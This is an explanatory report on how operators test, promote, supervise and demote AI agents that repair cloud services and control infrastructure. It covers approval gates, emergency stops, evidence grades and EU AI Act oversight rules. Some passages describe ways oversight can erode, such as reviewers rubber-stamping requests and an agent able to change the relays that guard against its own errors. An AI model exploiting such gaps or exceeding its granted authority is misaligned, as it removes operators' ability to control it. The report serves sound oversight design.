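The third assumption is bounded risk, which STRATUS implements as the limit of 20 commands. This keeps each transaction fairly simple, but a single command can restart all 20 payment servers. Harm may also appear too late for the severity test to detect. A configuration change that causes a slow memory leak would pass the test after five minutes, and STRATUS would keep it. Limiting the blast radius and waiting longer before the test would reduce these risks, but the longer wait would also give other people more time to change the same settings.

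### What STRATUS achieved in tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two benchmarks, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries, but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| No retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |

The best competing agents solved 46.2% of the problems on AIOpsLab and 9.2% on ITBench. STRATUS was slower because it often needed several attempts. It averaged about 14 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, while its closest competitor averaged under four.

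The AIOpsLab results are strong evidence that undo helps, even with only 13 problems. STRATUS solved nine of them with undo and three without it. Repairs that started from the state left by a failed attempt hardly ever worked.

Undo made no difference to the success rate on ITBench because, in eight problems, STRATUS cleared the fault by restarting the affected pods. The software that had injected the fault no longer recognised the pods after the restart. Most of STRATUS's nine successes on ITBench are therefore weak evidence that it can repair faults that survive a restart, such as the problem with the payment service's cache. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting pods may not work in reality.

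### Narya, a narrower system with better evidence

The strongest evidence from live operation comes from an older system without a language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which Microsoft had run on its Azure cloud for 15 months. Narya predicts which physical machines are about to fail and tries to protect the virtual machines on them. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that a customer rents, and one physical machine may host many.

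Narya can stop placing new virtual machines on a suspect host, move the existing ones elsewhere, restart the host's operating system while preserving them, send the host for repair, or do nothing. It chooses among combinations of these actions that engineers prepared in advance, and a rate limit prevents it from taking too many hosts out of use at once.

Narya ran experiments on the live cloud to find out which action worked best. For each kind of predicted failure, it randomly assigned hosts to different actions and counted the interruptions that followed, including those on hosts that received the moved virtual machines. A later version shifted more hosts to the actions with better results but kept trying the others. It generally waited 10 to 30 days before evaluating an action.

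Narya reduced interruptions by 26% compared with Microsoft's previous fixed policy. Always choosing the best of the tested actions would have reduced them by 35%. Both figures are estimates for March 2020 and cover only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targeted. In other months of 2020, the reduction was mostly between 20% and 40%. In their review, Zhao and colleagues found no other system with a controlled measurement of results in production.

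Narya achieved this even though only about 79% of its warnings were correct and it caught only 51% of the relevant failures. False alarms did limited damage because many of the actions were mild, such as moving a virtual machine with only a brief pause. An incident agent with an imperfect diagnosis could benefit in the same way from a short list of mild actions.

The engineers also experimented with restarting the operating system on hosts with a disk-controller error, which had looked promising in offline tests. Narya attempted this on 51 hosts and succeeded on none, because the hosts did not meet the conditions for a safe restart. For another fault, doing nothing at first looked slightly better than moving the virtual machines, but moving them became the better choice in late March. Levy and colleagues were not sure what had changed.

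Narya's measure of success, the count of interruptions, missed some kinds of harm, so Microsoft began monitoring customers' support tickets. The payment team should do the same, since none of its four postconditions would detect a customer who had been charged twice.

A successor to Narya has been running since 2024. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports that the successor further reduced reboots by more than 36%.

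Most teams can't copy Narya's experiments. Azure handled hundreds to thousands of repair requests a day, while a payment team may see a particular kind of incident twice a year. Randomly assigning "do nothing" is also easier before a failure than during an outage. But even a small team can start with a few well-defined actions and record what happens after each one.

### Google's execution service and emergency stop

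Actus is Google's control software between AI Operator and production. AI Operator can choose only from the tools that Actus makes available, and Actus fills in the details to turn each request into an exact plan. Its check for conflicting actions and its rate limits matter most when several agents work at once, since ten of them might each try to remove one group of servers from service.

This separation means that a new or manipulated model gains no extra power over production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want the underlying tools to be incapable of taking down production by themselves, whoever calls them. But the checks mainly establish that an action is safe to run, not that it is the right action. A request to roll back a healthy release could pass all of them if there was an open incident, enough capacity and no conflicting change.

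Once an action has started, Actus keeps checking whether it has succeeded or failed. AI Operator then waits for a set period. If the alert clears, AI Operator stops; otherwise, it investigates again and looks for a different mitigation. A cleared alert is a weaker test than the payment team's postconditions, because the alert could clear while queues are still too long or before a fault returns after a restart.

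Google's "Red Button" can pause agents' actions, block new ones or revoke the agents' autonomy. Pausing every action in progress is fastest, but it can leave a change half finished. This is tolerable for the payment rollback, since the servers can run a mixture of 5.2 and 5.3 for a while. Interrupting a database failover is more dangerous, because the old and new copies might both accept payments. For such actions, it may be safer to block new ones and let the current one finish. Teams should decide beforehand where each kind of action can safely stop, because they won't have time to work it out after pressing the button.

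### Why rollback gets harder when changes come quickly

A release is difficult to roll back once many other changes have followed it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". The faster a team releases software, the more changes accumulate before anyone notices a fault that is slow to appear.

Suppose three changes follow the faulty payment release, and each has a 5% chance of containing something the company can't afford to lose, such as a security fix. The chance that a rollback removes at least one of these is:

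*1 − 0.95³ = 14%*

If the team releases four times as fast, 12 changes follow and the chance rises to 46%. This calculation treats the changes as independent, although they often build on one another. Another service may already rely on something a newer payment release introduced, or that release may have written data the old one can't read.

In the payment incident, a feature switch of the kind Google recommends could turn off the new cache but keep the correction to refund receipts that the rollback removes. Developers must have built the switch in advance, though, and turning off a full cache might not empty it, so the servers could still need a restart.

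Google also wants AI to write and deploy a targeted fix during the incident (fixing forward). This keeps all the later changes, but it puts new code into a failing service, whereas version 5.2 has already run in production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect traditional waiting periods after a release to become a bottleneck and want faster automated checks. These should work well for errors that appear at once but are less likely to catch a leak that takes three hours to fill the memory. Faster releases may therefore make the worst rollbacks more common.

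### Handing over to a person

STRATUS may retry up to nine times, and it needed at least five retries in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. Repeated retries are useful in a test environment, but on a live payment service, nine failed repairs could expose customers to the "hidden" severity nine times.

Suppose the rollback frees the memory, but payment calls are still slow. The agent gets approval to limit checkout's retries, which removes the extra requests without restoring normal speed. At 15:20 it gives up. The engineer needs a short account of the current situation before the full history of the investigation:

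| Part | What the engineer sees at 15:20 |
|---|---|
| Current harm | Payment calls average 400 milliseconds, and checkout is missing its objective. |
| Tried | The rollback freed the memory. The limit on retries removed the extra requests. Neither restored normal speed. |
| Changed and still in place | All 20 servers run 5.2. The rollout of 5.3 has stopped. Checkout can retry only 60 times a minute. |
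| Still in progress | Automatic scaling is adding two payment servers. No agent action is running. |
| Best remaining lead | Calls to the card network have been slow since 14:50. The agent has not investigated why. |
| Agent's authority | Read-only. The execution service has cancelled its pending requests. |

The list of changes should come from the execution service's records, because the agent's summary could leave something out. It should also include changes made by people and other automation. The two extra servers might otherwise confuse an engineer trying to work out why database load has risen.

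When the engineer takes over, the execution service should withdraw the agent's write permission for the affected services, cancel its scheduled retries and bring any running action to a safe stopping point. It should also withdraw write permission from other agents that could change those services. Otherwise, the engineer could be trying to understand a failure while agents are still altering it, a situation Hochstein warns about. The agent can still run queries for the engineer, but only a person should be able to restore its write permission.

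STRATUS's results suggest that an agent should normally undo its failed repairs before handing over, so that the engineer has only the original fault to deal with. The payment incident is an exception because the rollback and the limit on retries each fixed part of the problem. Undoing them at 15:20 would bring back the memory leak and the retry storm while the engineer was looking into the card network.

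## When an agent should be given more authority, or less

In the payment incident, the agent identified the right release as the cause, and the rollback freed the memory. That one success is very little evidence for letting the agent roll back releases without asking, and every test the team could run to get more evidence leaves something out.

### From past incidents to live repairs

Zhao and colleagues order the possible tests so that each is more realistic and riskier than the last. They argue that nobody should claim more for an agent than the most realistic test it has undergone can support. The table below follows their order and adds a step for approved actions.

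| Test | What the payment team would do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | Give the agent stored telemetry and compare its answers with what engineers found | Whether it can diagnose the team's own kinds of failure | Whether a repair that nobody tried would have worked |
| Sandbox | Break a copy of the payment service and let the agent repair it | Whether its repairs work, and what else they damage | How it handles failures that nobody thought to create |
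| Shadow mode | Let the agent investigate live incidents without changing anything | Whether it copes with current systems and incomplete data | What its repairs would have done |
| Approved actions | Let it make repairs that an engineer has approved | How real repairs turn out | How often it would do harm if nobody filtered its proposals |
| Limited autonomy | Let it restart single servers at quiet times without asking | How it performs alone, within those limits | How it performs outside them, and how often rare failures occur |

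Testing an agent on past incidents takes little effort, but the records reflect hindsight. Teams mostly keep good records of failures they noticed and understood, and those records often include evidence that engineers collected only after they suspected the cause. A fair replay would give the agent only the information that was available when the alert went off.

Shadow mode avoids hindsight, but the team has to decide who sees the agent's answers. An on-call engineer who reads them first may agree out of deference to the agent. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and agents, therefore has a shadow mode that stores the agent's output without delivering it. It also recommends recording whether the agent's performance holds up across shifts and teams, and how often it declines to answer. An agent that agrees with engineers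 95% of the time may be declining all but the easy incidents.

### How strong the published evidence is

Zhao and colleagues also grade the evidence behind published systems:

| Grade | Kind of evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested design | At most, that the design is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including deliberately caused faults | How accurate the system is compared with others |
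| E2 | Replayed production incidents | How it does on realistic cases, with hindsight |
| E3 | A deployment, shadow trial or user study | That people use it |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether it improves recovery, and what harm it does |

Each grade applies only to the part of a system that researchers evaluated. If a company uses an agent's data collector in production but has tested the agent's diagnoses only on old incidents, the diagnoses do not get the higher grade.

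Twelve of the 22 language-model systems in the survey have some E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. Of the two systems that can make changes, Nissist has E3 evidence from its user study and STRATUS has E1 evidence from test environments. Neither has E4 evidence. The only E4 result Zhao and colleagues found is for Narya, which has no language model. They explain that evidence gets thinner as systems get more authority because testing an action in production exposes customers to the mistakes the test is meant to measure.

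A higher grade doesn't always mean better evidence about repairs. STRATUS has repaired running systems but gets only E1 because researchers caused the faults, while a system that has only read old incident records can get E2. A team that wants an agent to restart servers would learn more from a test like STRATUS's.

Companies' own figures mostly show that people use their agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that Azure SRE Agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. It had earlier reported 35,000 incidents handled autonomously in nine months. The two figures probably count different things, since half of 1.5 million is more than 20 times 35,000. Some of these incidents might also have cleared up without any repair, and neither figure shows how many.

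### The AWS runbook study

A study at AWS illustrates how little a deployment can establish without a comparison group. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) followed a team of eight on-call engineers through 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks. The agent consulted the team's runbook, searched logs and posted a first assessment after a median of 36 seconds. After eight weeks, it also began comparing each closed ticket with the runbook and suggesting edits to it. Engineers made all the decisions about repairs and runbook changes.

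D'Antonio and Xie measured how long tickets stayed open, how many runbook changes engineers made, and how the runbook's text changed. They report that incidents were resolved faster, but their weekly figures don't support this. From the first phase to the second, the average time open rose from 4.2 to 4.7 days for tickets from automatic alarms and from 7.8 to 9.6 days for customers' tickets. Weekly averages for alarm tickets ranged from under one day to almost 13, so the study can't establish that the agent slowed the team down either.

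The agent worked on every ticket, so there was no control group, and D'Antonio and Xie give no resolution times from before it was deployed. Resolution time also depends on many things outside the team's control. D'Antonio and Xie say they wanted to measure time to diagnosis, but the ticketing system did not record it.

The effect on the runbook is unclear too. It grew by a third, from about 61,000 to 82,000 words, but a longer runbook isn't necessarily more useful. The paper gives a total of 28 runbook changes, but its weekly figures add up to 49. Of those 49, engineers made 28 in the first phase, for 77 tickets, and 21 in the second, for 155 tickets. So they updated the runbook less often per ticket after the agent began to suggest edits, perhaps because they were busier.

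Human review was still useful. The agent once suggested adding a check of a log file that did not exist, and a reviewer discarded the suggestion. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because that can reinforce a wrong answer. The engineers wanted to keep the system, which is good evidence that they found it helpful. They could have tested whether it saved time by switching it off for a random half of the alarms, much as Google did when testing its incident hypotheses.

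### How Google tests an agent before promoting it

Google's main test uses past incidents, so each incident needs a known correct answer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of incident record. Programs label Bronze records using rules of thumb, and human experts verify Gold records. Programs also produce Silver records, but Google calibrates these against the Gold records and requires a minimum quality.

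Bad labels distort an agent's score. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect agent will appear right only 90% of the time, while an agent that makes the same mistakes as the labelling program will look better than it is. Google therefore keeps sending a varied sample of incidents to experts and uses their answers to estimate the agent's true precision.

Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades each investigation against one that experts have verified. A fixed program then scores the proposed mitigation, which has to match the verified one exactly. If the verified mitigation were "roll back the payment service from 5.3 to 5.2", then "roll back the payment service" would fail because it leaves out the versions. When AI Operator fails, a language model writes a critique and files a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

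Exact matching is a sensible standard for an agent that may act alone, because a vague proposal can't be carried out safely. But it can mark good answers wrong. If the engineer rolled back the payment release and the agent proposed switching off the new cache, both repairs might have worked. An agent can also score well by copying a repair that engineers chose badly or recorded carelessly.

Google gives agents autonomy only in specific, well-bounded scenarios, after they achieve "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against the Gold records. Other companies can copy this method, but Google doesn't say what success rates it requires or how many incidents it counts.

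Promoting one scenario at a time is sound because success with one kind of action reveals little about another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on running such systems, points out that hundreds of clean service restarts establish nothing about whether an agent can safely replace passwords and keys. Promotions can also be easy to overlook. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts any change as a promotion if it allows a consequential request that the old limits would have blocked. By that standard, letting the payment agent restart three servers at once instead of one requires new evidence.

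### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent has handled *n* independent incidents without a bad action. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of such a clean record is *(1 − e)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

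The first row means that ten clean cases can't rule out an agent that errs in a quarter of cases, because such an agent still has about a 6% chance of a clean record. It does not mean that the agent will probably fail that often. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that if every error rate were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure in the eleventh case would be about 8%.

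Microsoft advises customers to watch Azure SRE Agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then automate the patterns they consistently approve. If the payment agent proposes a server restart three times a week, the team would see six cases in two weeks, for an upper bound of 39%, and 12 cases in four weeks, for an upper bound of 22%. A company with hundreds of similar incidents a month could learn much more in the same time, so the advice should specify a number of cases rather than weeks.

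The right number of clean cases depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In the earlier decision rule, asking for approval cost $1,000 and the reviewer caught 60% of unsound actions. For a given amount of harm, these figures determine the error rate below which approval costs more than it saves, and the number of clean cases needed to bring the upper bound on the agent's error rate down to that level.

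| Loss from a mistake | Approval costs more than it saves if the error rate is below | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (restarting one server) | Any error rate | None |
| $20,000 | 8.3% | 35 |
| $500,000 (failing over the database) | 0.33% | 898 |

Microsoft's advice is therefore good enough for restarts, which need almost no track record. For an action that could cost $20,000, a team that sees three cases a week would have enough evidence in about 12 weeks. If the database needs a failover twice a year, collecting 898 cases would take about 450 years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that a team's own records can never justify autonomy for some rare, dangerous actions, even if every result so far has been good.

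These are minimum numbers, because real cases are rarely independent. If the same memory leak prompts ten restarts in a week, the team has learned about one incident rather than ten. Even a low error rate can produce many failures if the agent acts often enough. Taneja and Weber calculate that at an error rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

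Their own product, a gate that checks an agent's commands, counts consecutive approvals and resets to zero after a rejection. By default, it lets an operator trust a type of action after ten approvals in a row, which they admit is too few. To keep the error rate below 5%, they would require 59. They estimate that an agent with an error rate of exactly 5% would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row.

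The reset makes the rule look stricter than it is. An agent that keeps trying will eventually get 59 clean cases in a row by luck, even if its error rate is too high. A better rule would set the number of cases in advance and count every failure. With one failure, the team would need 93 cases in total to get the upper bound below 5%.

### Why approvals are weaker evidence than outcomes

Microsoft's advice also relies on approvals, which show only that an engineer agreed to an action. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for giving agents more freedom as they improve, notes that a low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Experiments and code-review records give good reason to worry that reviewers do stop checking.

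If approval has become a formality, the agent already has more authority than the team intended. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends judging an approval process by evidence such as how long reviewers take, how often they edit or refuse requests, and whether they catch planted errors. If engineers approve every request in three seconds, the agent has bounded autonomy in practice, but without the limits a team would normally set before granting it.

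A reviewer's edits can also hide an agent's errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time range or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would make the same mistake each time if it acted alone.

Verified outcomes are better evidence than approvals. After the rollback, the team would check that latency, queues and memory have all recovered, and would add any later reversal to the original record. If engineers approve more proposals unchanged but also roll back more of the agent's actions, they are probably reviewing the proposals less carefully.

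But outcomes have a gap of their own, because the team sees them only for actions that reviewers let through. Suppose the agent proposes 100 repairs, ten of them wrong, and engineers stop six of the ten:

- The approval rate is 94%.
- Of the 94 repairs that run, 90 are sound, a success rate of about 96%.
- Without the engineers, only 90% of the repairs would have been sound.

The last figure matters most for promotion. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that a record of approved actions measures the failure rate under review, while the team needs the rate without review, and they know of no way to determine that rate from the record alone. The payment team can get a better estimate of it by also counting as a failure every proposal that an engineer corrected or refused because it was wrong. It should also keep proposals that expired unanswered and check later whether they were sound.

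### What should take authority away

An agent's record applies only to the agent, tools and service that produced it. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat promotion as reversible and recommend withdrawing it when any of these changes materially.

| What changes | Why the old record may not apply | What the payment team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its tools | The record belongs to a different combination | Repeat the tests before the new version may act alone |
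| The telemetry, for example because the service now records fewer traces | The agent may no longer see the evidence it relied on | Return the agent to shadow mode |
| Refusals, edits or rollbacks become more common | The agent may have got worse, or the service may have changed | Require approval for that kind of action |
| An incident is unlike those in the record | Success with familiar incidents reveals little about it | Require approval during this incident |

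Operators should be cautious with a new model even if it scores better on general benchmarks. When Tian and colleagues created overlapping failures, the same agent design left users much worse off with one model and slightly better off with another. *Soei* (2026), a proposed system for overseeing coding agents, would automatically lower an agent's authority if it did worse when it repeated earlier tests after a model upgrade.

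At three cases a week, collecting 59 clean cases takes about 20 weeks, and the vendor may well replace the model before then. If the team restarts the count after every upgrade, the agent may never gain any authority, but if the team carries the old record over, it is relying on evidence about a model it no longer uses.

It is probably best to keep the old version in charge while testing the new one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar procedure for agents that modify themselves. The new version must pass offline tests before it runs with limited traffic or permissions. If it fails, the old version returns, but this does not undo changes the new one made to other systems. For agents that can change records, the paper suggests shadow mode or approval instead of an immediate live trial. The payment team could replay all its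 past incidents overnight and then run the new model in shadow mode for a few weeks, if the vendor still offers the old one.

If an agent follows a runbook, teams should also treat edits to the runbook as changes to the agent. In the AWS study, a reviewer caught the step that referred to a missing log file. If the edit had gone through, the agent could have repeated the mistake in every later incident of that kind.

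Removing authority should take much less evidence than granting it, because an unnecessary approval step delays a repair by a few minutes, while a bad action can do far more harm. For single-server restarts, the payment team might require approval again after two bad restarts in any batch of 20. An agent that errs 1% of the time would trigger this rule in about 2% of batches, while one that errs 10% of the time would trigger it in about 61%. A single mistake that causes serious harm should be enough to require approval again.

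The team should set a minimum waiting period between demoting an agent and restoring its authority, so that the agent does not gain and lose authority every few days. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* recommends such cool-down periods and requires the system to store the history where the agent can't alter it.

Unfamiliar incidents are the hardest trigger to automate, because the agent may not recognise them. The team can instead list the conditions under which the agent may act alone, and have software outside the model require approval whenever any condition is not met. This check will still miss a new fault with familiar symptoms, which is another reason to page an engineer after the first failed repair.

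Promoting the agent also removes some of the evidence that would justify demoting it later. Once it restarts servers without asking, the payment team can no longer measure how often engineers refuse or edit its requests. To replace those measures, an engineer would need to review a random sample of the agent's restarts each week, including some that appeared to work. The team should also measure what happens when the agent calls for help. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests recording whether the agent escalated the right cases, how long a person took to gain competent control, and what the agent did in the meantime.

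## Power grids, telecoms and industrial plant, and what the law requires

If the payment agent restarts the wrong server, the server is usually working again within a minute, but if a control system burns out a large transformer, the replacement may take more than a year to arrive. Because actions on physical equipment may be impossible to undo, engineers rely more on a safe state, a condition in which the equipment can do no harm. A conveyor belt can be put in a safe state by stopping it. A power grid has no equally simple safe state, because switching it off causes the outage its operators are trying to prevent.

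Physical faults can also develop faster than people can react. When a high-voltage line short-circuits, protective relays usually disconnect it in about a tenth of a second, before anyone could approve it. People make the slower decisions, such as how to reroute power afterwards. The relays must keep working whatever an agent proposes or an engineer approves. An agent that could change their settings could disable the protection against its own mistakes.

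The operator often has a legal duty too. EU electricity law, for example, makes the company that runs a high-voltage grid responsible for keeping it secure and reliable. Buying an AI system doesn't transfer that duty to the seller.

### Advice for grid operators

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a tool called GridOptions in its control room to deal with congestion, which occurs when more power flows through part of the grid than the equipment can safely carry. Viebahn et al. (2025), who evaluated how operators experience the tool, describe congestion as a major risk because it can cause cascading failures. When an overloaded line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too.

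GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving grid congestion. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), its only mode is "AI-assisted full human control". The tool is therefore read-only, and the operator chooses what to do and does it. Offering several plans probably encourages more thought than offering one recommendation with an approval button, but the operator still sees only the plans the tool has found.

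An earlier research design automated slightly more. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapted an agent trained to control a grid by itself so that it advises an operator instead. One component monitors the grid for line outages and breached limits, and the agent then recommends actions and projects their effects. The design is approval-gated, so the system applies an action to the grid and displays the result only after the operator confirms it. According to the paper, the decision is left to a person to preserve human control and accountability. Recommendations take under three seconds, so nearly all the waiting time is available for human judgement.

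TenneT and its French counterpart RTE are also partners in AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project has built simulations for testing AI with human operators and developed methods for measuring trust and workload. An open-source successor, AINETUS, is still at the "sandbox" stage, according to its host, LF Energy. Simulations and user studies can show whether operators find a tool usable, but not whether it prevents overloads on a live grid.

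Newer assistants have kept the same boundary. The German engineering association VDE (2026) describes GridCompanion, which the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented in April 2026. GridCompanion helps control-room staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid, and it runs entirely on the operator's own computers.

### A telecom failure that outlasted its rollback

TM Forum, a telecom industry association, rates networks from level 0 (manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). At level 4, software analyses problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network, while people set its goals. A level describes how a network runs in general, so it doesn't specify who must approve a particular change.

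An outage at AT&T in February 2024 shows why that matters, although an employee rather than an AI agent made the change. According to the US Federal Communications Commission's report, the employee added a misconfigured component to the live network during routine night maintenance. A colleague should have reviewed the change first, but nobody did. Three minutes after the change, the network entered a protective mode and disconnected every device. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls and more than 25,000 attempts to reach emergency services.

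AT&T reversed the change in about two hours, but full recovery took at least 12 hours, partly because the systems that register phones could not handle so many reconnecting at once. In the payment incident, checkout's retries could similarly keep the service overloaded after a successful rollback. A telecom repair agent would therefore need a plan for reconnecting devices gradually, and the engineer who approves the rollback should see that plan.

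### Direct control of data-centre cooling

Google has gone further in automating the cooling of its data centres. In 2016, a system from its AI company DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided which to apply. In 2018, Google let the system control the equipment directly.

The cooling system DeepMind described in 2018 reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and chooses those that should save the most within safety limits. It rejects any action for which its confidence is too low. The local control system then checks the instructions against the operators' own limits before carrying them out. This is bounded autonomy with a human on the loop, since operators supervise and can take back control at any time, after which conventional rules run the cooling. DeepMind reported average energy savings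 of about 30%.

In a 2022 paper, DeepMind and Google researchers reported savings of 9% and 13% in live experiments with a similar approach in two commercial buildings. These savings are smaller, but still worthwhile if the safety limits hold.

Cooling is better suited to direct control than a power grid is. Temperatures usually change over minutes, sensors soon reveal a poor decision, and a conventional controller can take over. A wrong switching action on a grid could disconnect a city before anyone intervened. The cooling system also has a narrow task, unlike an agent that might have to diagnose any fault in a plant. The cooling system's record is therefore weak evidence for giving a language model similar freedom.

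### Official guidance for industrial plant

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The main official advice on using AI with it is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the US and six other countries.

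The guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It places them mainly in a company's business network, where they can work on data exported from the plant. Smaller predictive models, which might detect a failing pump, typically run closer to the equipment. CISA prefers that the plant send data out to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent connection into the plant that an attacker could exploit.

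CISA's advice on oversight depends on whether the AI system only advises or also controls equipment. Recommendations can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes. When AI controls equipment, CISA advises operators to limit what it does without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices. If AI updates the control logic, the plant should have points at which a person steps in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the system's state.

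Suppose an agent at a water plant recommends a higher chlorine dose because one sensor reads low. An operator following the guidance would compare that reading with a second sensor's before approving the change. A conventional controller should also cap the dose, in case both the agent and the operator are wrong.

CISA also recommends that AI-enabled processes be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators decide in advance how poorly the AI system must perform before they switch. Staff should know how to bypass the system, keep their manual skills, and check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensor readings or their own senses.

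CISA's position conflicts with Google's view that preserving manual intervention skills can be counterproductive. CISA's position is more convincing for a plant whose fallback is a person operating a valve, because that fallback works only if the person has practised. Manual skill is less useful when the process is too fast or too large for people to run, and the plant then needs a conventional automatic controller instead.

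The guidance is voluntary and leaves each operator to determine which actions are critical enough to need approval and how long a reviewer should have to decide. According to the guidance, current international standards for AI mostly suit ordinary computing rather than industrial plant.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the supplier (the "provider" in the Act) must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to:

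- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it in a safe state.

The supplier can build these measures into the system or specify them for the customer (the "deployer") to put in place. Article 26 requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

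Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a supervised cooling system with a reliable override could comply, while a system whose approver cannot understand the requests might not. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. A grid company that wants a second approver for dangerous switching must set that rule itself.

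### Would a cloud repair agent count as high-risk?

The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this category narrowly. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that a system falls into the category only if it is intended for use as a safety component, serves one of the listed sectors, and is used by an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity.

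Cloud computing, data centres and public telecom networks are all critical digital infrastructure, so a large cloud provider could meet the second and third conditions. The first condition is harder to meet. In the Commission's draft, a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre is a safety component, but systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load are not. The table applies the draft to five systems.

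| System | Listed sector and critical entity? | Safety component? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment agent at an online shop | No | No | Not high-risk |
| A similar agent that restarts servers and rolls back software at a designated cloud provider | Yes | Probably not, since it maintains service quality | Probably not high-risk |
| An agent that controls fire alarms at the same provider | Yes | Yes | High-risk |
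| An agent that saves energy on cooling there, with separate protection against overheating | Yes | Probably not | Probably not high-risk |
| A read-only system that detects anomalies for a designated grid operator and supports decisions about grid stability | Yes | Yes, according to the draft | High-risk |

The category depends on the risk of physical harm, not on the agent's authority level. The agent in the second row can change production systems, while the one in the last row can't change anything. A company can't treat "not high-risk" as a sign that an agent is safe to run without approval, because a wrong database failover could still ruin an online shop.

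Adding a human does not remove a system from the high-risk category either, because the European Commission treats oversight as a duty that follows from that classification. The Act exempts some systems with narrow or preparatory tasks, and the human's role can help show that a task qualifies. But a supplier can't avoid the classification by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts, because under the draft, linked agents are assessed as a whole if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

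The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The amended Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, service efficiency or automation, but a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

This second rule is hard to apply when a designated telecom operator uses an agent to repair network software and a bad repair could block emergency calls, as the AT&T change did. The operator could argue that the agent only maintains service quality and does not directly protect anything physical. A regulator could reply that people might die if the agent failed. Neither the amended Act nor the draft clearly settles the question, though under the draft it would matter whether a backup could prevent the harm. An operator in this position would be wise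 to prepare for the high-risk rules.

Customers can also change an agent's legal status. A company that connects a general repair agent to its fire-protection system may become the legal provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the supplier's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must then share documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system.

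The July amendments left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the date it takes effect. For critical infrastructure and the other uses on the same list, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. A system in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union does not specify whether replacing an agent's language model is a significant change, which matters because suppliers replace models often.

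### Who answers for an approved mistake?

Suppose an AI assistant at a grid company reports that a repair crew has left a power line and recommends switching the line back on. The dispatcher approves, but one worker is still on the line and is seriously injured. The dispatcher, the company and the assistant's supplier could each bear some responsibility, and the details would depend on national law.

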